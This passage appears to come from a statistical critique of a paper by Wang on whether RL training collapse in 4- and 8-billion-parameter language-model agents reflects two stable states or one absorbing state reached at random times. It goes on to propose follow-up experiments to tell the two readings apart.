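Seed 96 counts against the third claim, that the groups last. Wang treats this run as evidence for two groups, but it is also the best evidence that a run can leave the high-scoring group. Its agent scored 71.9% at step 40 and zero at step 85, so seed 42 might also have collapsed if its training had continued beyond step 150.

A single absorbing state that runs enter at random times fits these three histories well. The runs lasted about 20, 85 and 150 steps before they collapsed or training stopped. Two collapses in 255 total steps suggests a rate of roughly one per 130 steps. If that rate is constant, 31% of runs would still be working at step 150, and exactly two of three runs would have collapsed by then in 44% of three-run experiments.

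Wang's other experiments show that collapse times can vary this much. Two runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with the prediction reward, which differed only by seed, first scored zero at steps 55 and 85. If both had stopped at step 60, one would have been at zero and the other above it, even though both eventually collapsed. With the same reward but groups of eight attempts, the first zero came at step 135, close to the end of training.

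The paper concludes that with larger models, chance determines whether a run collapses, not just when. The three 8-billion-parameter runs do not establish this, because chance may affect only the timing, in which case the run that didn't collapse would have done so with more training.

Seed 42 may never have entered an absorbing state, so its recovery does not rule one out. Its three zero scores cover 96 failed episodes, and a model with a true success rate of 2% would fail all 96 about 14% of the time. In training, however, that model would complete at least one of its 32 attempts in 48% of steps, which would give GRPO a learning signal.

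When testing an early-warning rule, Wang defined a collapse as a success rate that falls to 6.5% or less and does not recover. Because this definition excludes runs that recover, it cannot be used to test whether collapse is permanent.

### What the controls show

The half-weight run used seed 0, which had collapsed at full weight, and Wang infers that the weight helps to cause the collapse. That may be right, but the comparison has only one run at each weight. If two thirds of runs collapse at full weight and halving the weight changes nothing, the half-weight run would still have a one-in-three chance of succeeding. Sharing a seed does not make the two runs a matched pair, because small differences grow quickly during training. If the weight does matter, Wang has found a threshold in the weight rather than a boundary between training states.

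Wang also calculates how likely the controls would be to stay healthy by chance. If neither the content of the predictions nor the weight matters, and two thirds of all runs with the auxiliary loss collapse, the shuffled and half-weight runs would both stay healthy with probability (1/3)², or 0.11. Including the run with only the changed prompt would lower this to 0.04, but Wang notes that this run may be unable to collapse in this way because it has no auxiliary loss.

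This calculation treats the collapse rate as known, but it was estimated from only three runs. The exact 95% interval for that rate runs from 9% to 99%, and over this range the probability of two healthy controls falls from 82% to less than 0.01%. If we treat all rates as equally likely beforehand and update on the two collapses in three runs, the probability is 0.20. Fisher's test, which does not need the rate, gives 0.30. The healthy controls are therefore quite compatible with a recipe in which neither the content nor the weight matters.

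The two controls also change different things, so combining them can't show which change matters. Finally, the comparison includes only one ordinary 8-billion-parameter run. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning for agents that act over many turns as inherently unstable. Some runs might therefore collapse even without an auxiliary loss, and one healthy baseline can't rule that out.

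### The closest test of the starting state

Wang did not continue any of the 8-billion-parameter runs from a saved state under identical conditions, so they don't test whether the starting state decides the outcome. But the paper includes something close to such a test for the 4-billion-parameter model with the prediction reward.

Wang continued a collapsed run from step 125, 70 steps after its first zero score, without the division by σ. A new model trained this way from the start had reached 52.9% on the 140 games. As Wang had predicted, the collapsed model scored zero in all 11 checks over the next 50 steps. Different starting points therefore led to different outcomes under the same reward rule, as bistability requires.

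Each start had only one run, the seeds differed, and the collapsed model had 50 steps to recover while the new one trained for 150. The collapsed model was also an extreme case, and a model that had only just collapsed might have recovered.

The result may not carry over to the auxiliary loss either. The prediction reward had almost no effect once the collapsed model's predictions were perfect. An auxiliary loss acts on the model directly and does not depend on differences between attempts, so it could keep changing a collapsed model.

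### What preregistration covered

Wang registered predictions by publishing a cryptographic digest of each one, a short code that would no longer match if the text changed. The registry has 25 entries, some of which cover several runs. Wang had also announced in the first version of the paper that replications would use seeds 42 and 96, so Wang is unlikely to have picked those seeds because of the results they gave.

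The record includes failed predictions. Wang expected larger models to collapse later under the prediction reward, but the 8-billion-parameter model first scored zero at step 65 and the 4-billion-parameter model at step 85. A prediction that larger groups would delay collapse also failed in part, because the run with groups of 16 collapsed slightly earlier than the run with groups of four.

However, the general rule only required a prediction to be registered before the run finished. If a run collapsed at step 20 of 150, the researcher could have seen the collapse and still had most of a day to register a prediction. Some entries were registered before launch, and the paper identifies them. The full registry covers the 8-billion-parameter auxiliary runs, but the paper prints none of the entries about them, so it does not show that Wang predicted two attractors before seeing the split.

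### A follow-up experiment

The step that takes the least compute is to retest saved checkpoints, which needs no training. If the checkpoints still exist, researchers could test seed 42 from its early slump and seed 0 from step 20 on 1,000 episodes each. If seed 42 succeeds in 2% of episodes and seed 0 in none, the two runs differed at those points despite their equal scores.

The next step is to train 13 new models with correct predictions at full weight, each with a fresh seed. If each run has a one-in-three chance of staying healthy, there is a 96% chance that at least two of the 13 will. The runs would take 10 to 13 days on one machine with eight graphics cards. Researchers should publish the plan before the first run starts, and it should define collapse by the success rate at a fixed step, whether or not the run later recovers. They should also save the full training state every five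 steps and record when each run collapses.

Continuing seed 42 would test whether its success lasts, but one run provides little information per step. If the collapse rate is constant, seed 42 would have to run for about 885 more steps without collapsing, almost six times its original length, before its survival became surprising at the 5% level. New runs would shorten this test. If nine of the 13 collapse at the rate estimated above, the four survivors would need only about 115 more steps each. Running them for at least 300 would be sensible, because the collapse rate may fall over time. The learning rate should stay at its original value throughout.

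Forks can show whether seed 96 was already heading for collapse when it scored 71.9%. Researchers could continue training from its state at step 40 eight times, with new data orders and sampling, for 110 steps each. This would take about as much compute as six full runs. They would also need to compare these forks with eight forks of seed 42, from a checkpoint where it scored about the same, because even a run that leaves a temporary state at random passes a point after which it is certain to collapse. If runs collapsed at a constant rate of one per 130 steps, about 58% of the forks from either state would collapse.

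| Test | Result that favours two attractors | Result that favours one absorbing state with random timing |
|---|---|---|
| 13 new seeds, with survivors trained for longer | Collapses stop, and the remaining runs keep working | Collapses continue until few runs or none are left |
| Longer run of seed 42 | It still works after about 885 more steps | It collapses |
| Forks of seeds 96 and 42 at similar scores | Nearly all forks of seed 96 collapse and hardly any of seed 42 do | Forks of both collapse at similar rates |

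Restarting the collapsed models would test whether they stay collapsed, as both readings predict. Researchers should continue seeds 0 and 96 from their final states for at least 300 steps without changing anything, and also from states saved soon after their first zero scores. If some of these models recover, the zero state is temporary and neither reading is right. Runs might then move both into and out of collapse, and a longer experiment would have to measure how often they do.

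The controls also need replication, to find out what causes the collapses. Eight runs with shuffled predictions at full weight and eight with correct predictions at half weight would test the two changes separately. If each of the 13 new full-weight runs has a two-thirds chance of collapsing and a control never collapses, Fisher's one-sided test has about a 97% chance of detecting the difference. If the shuffled runs collapse about as often as those 13 runs, correct predictions are not the source of the risk. Eight more baseline runs would show whether collapse requires the auxiliary loss.
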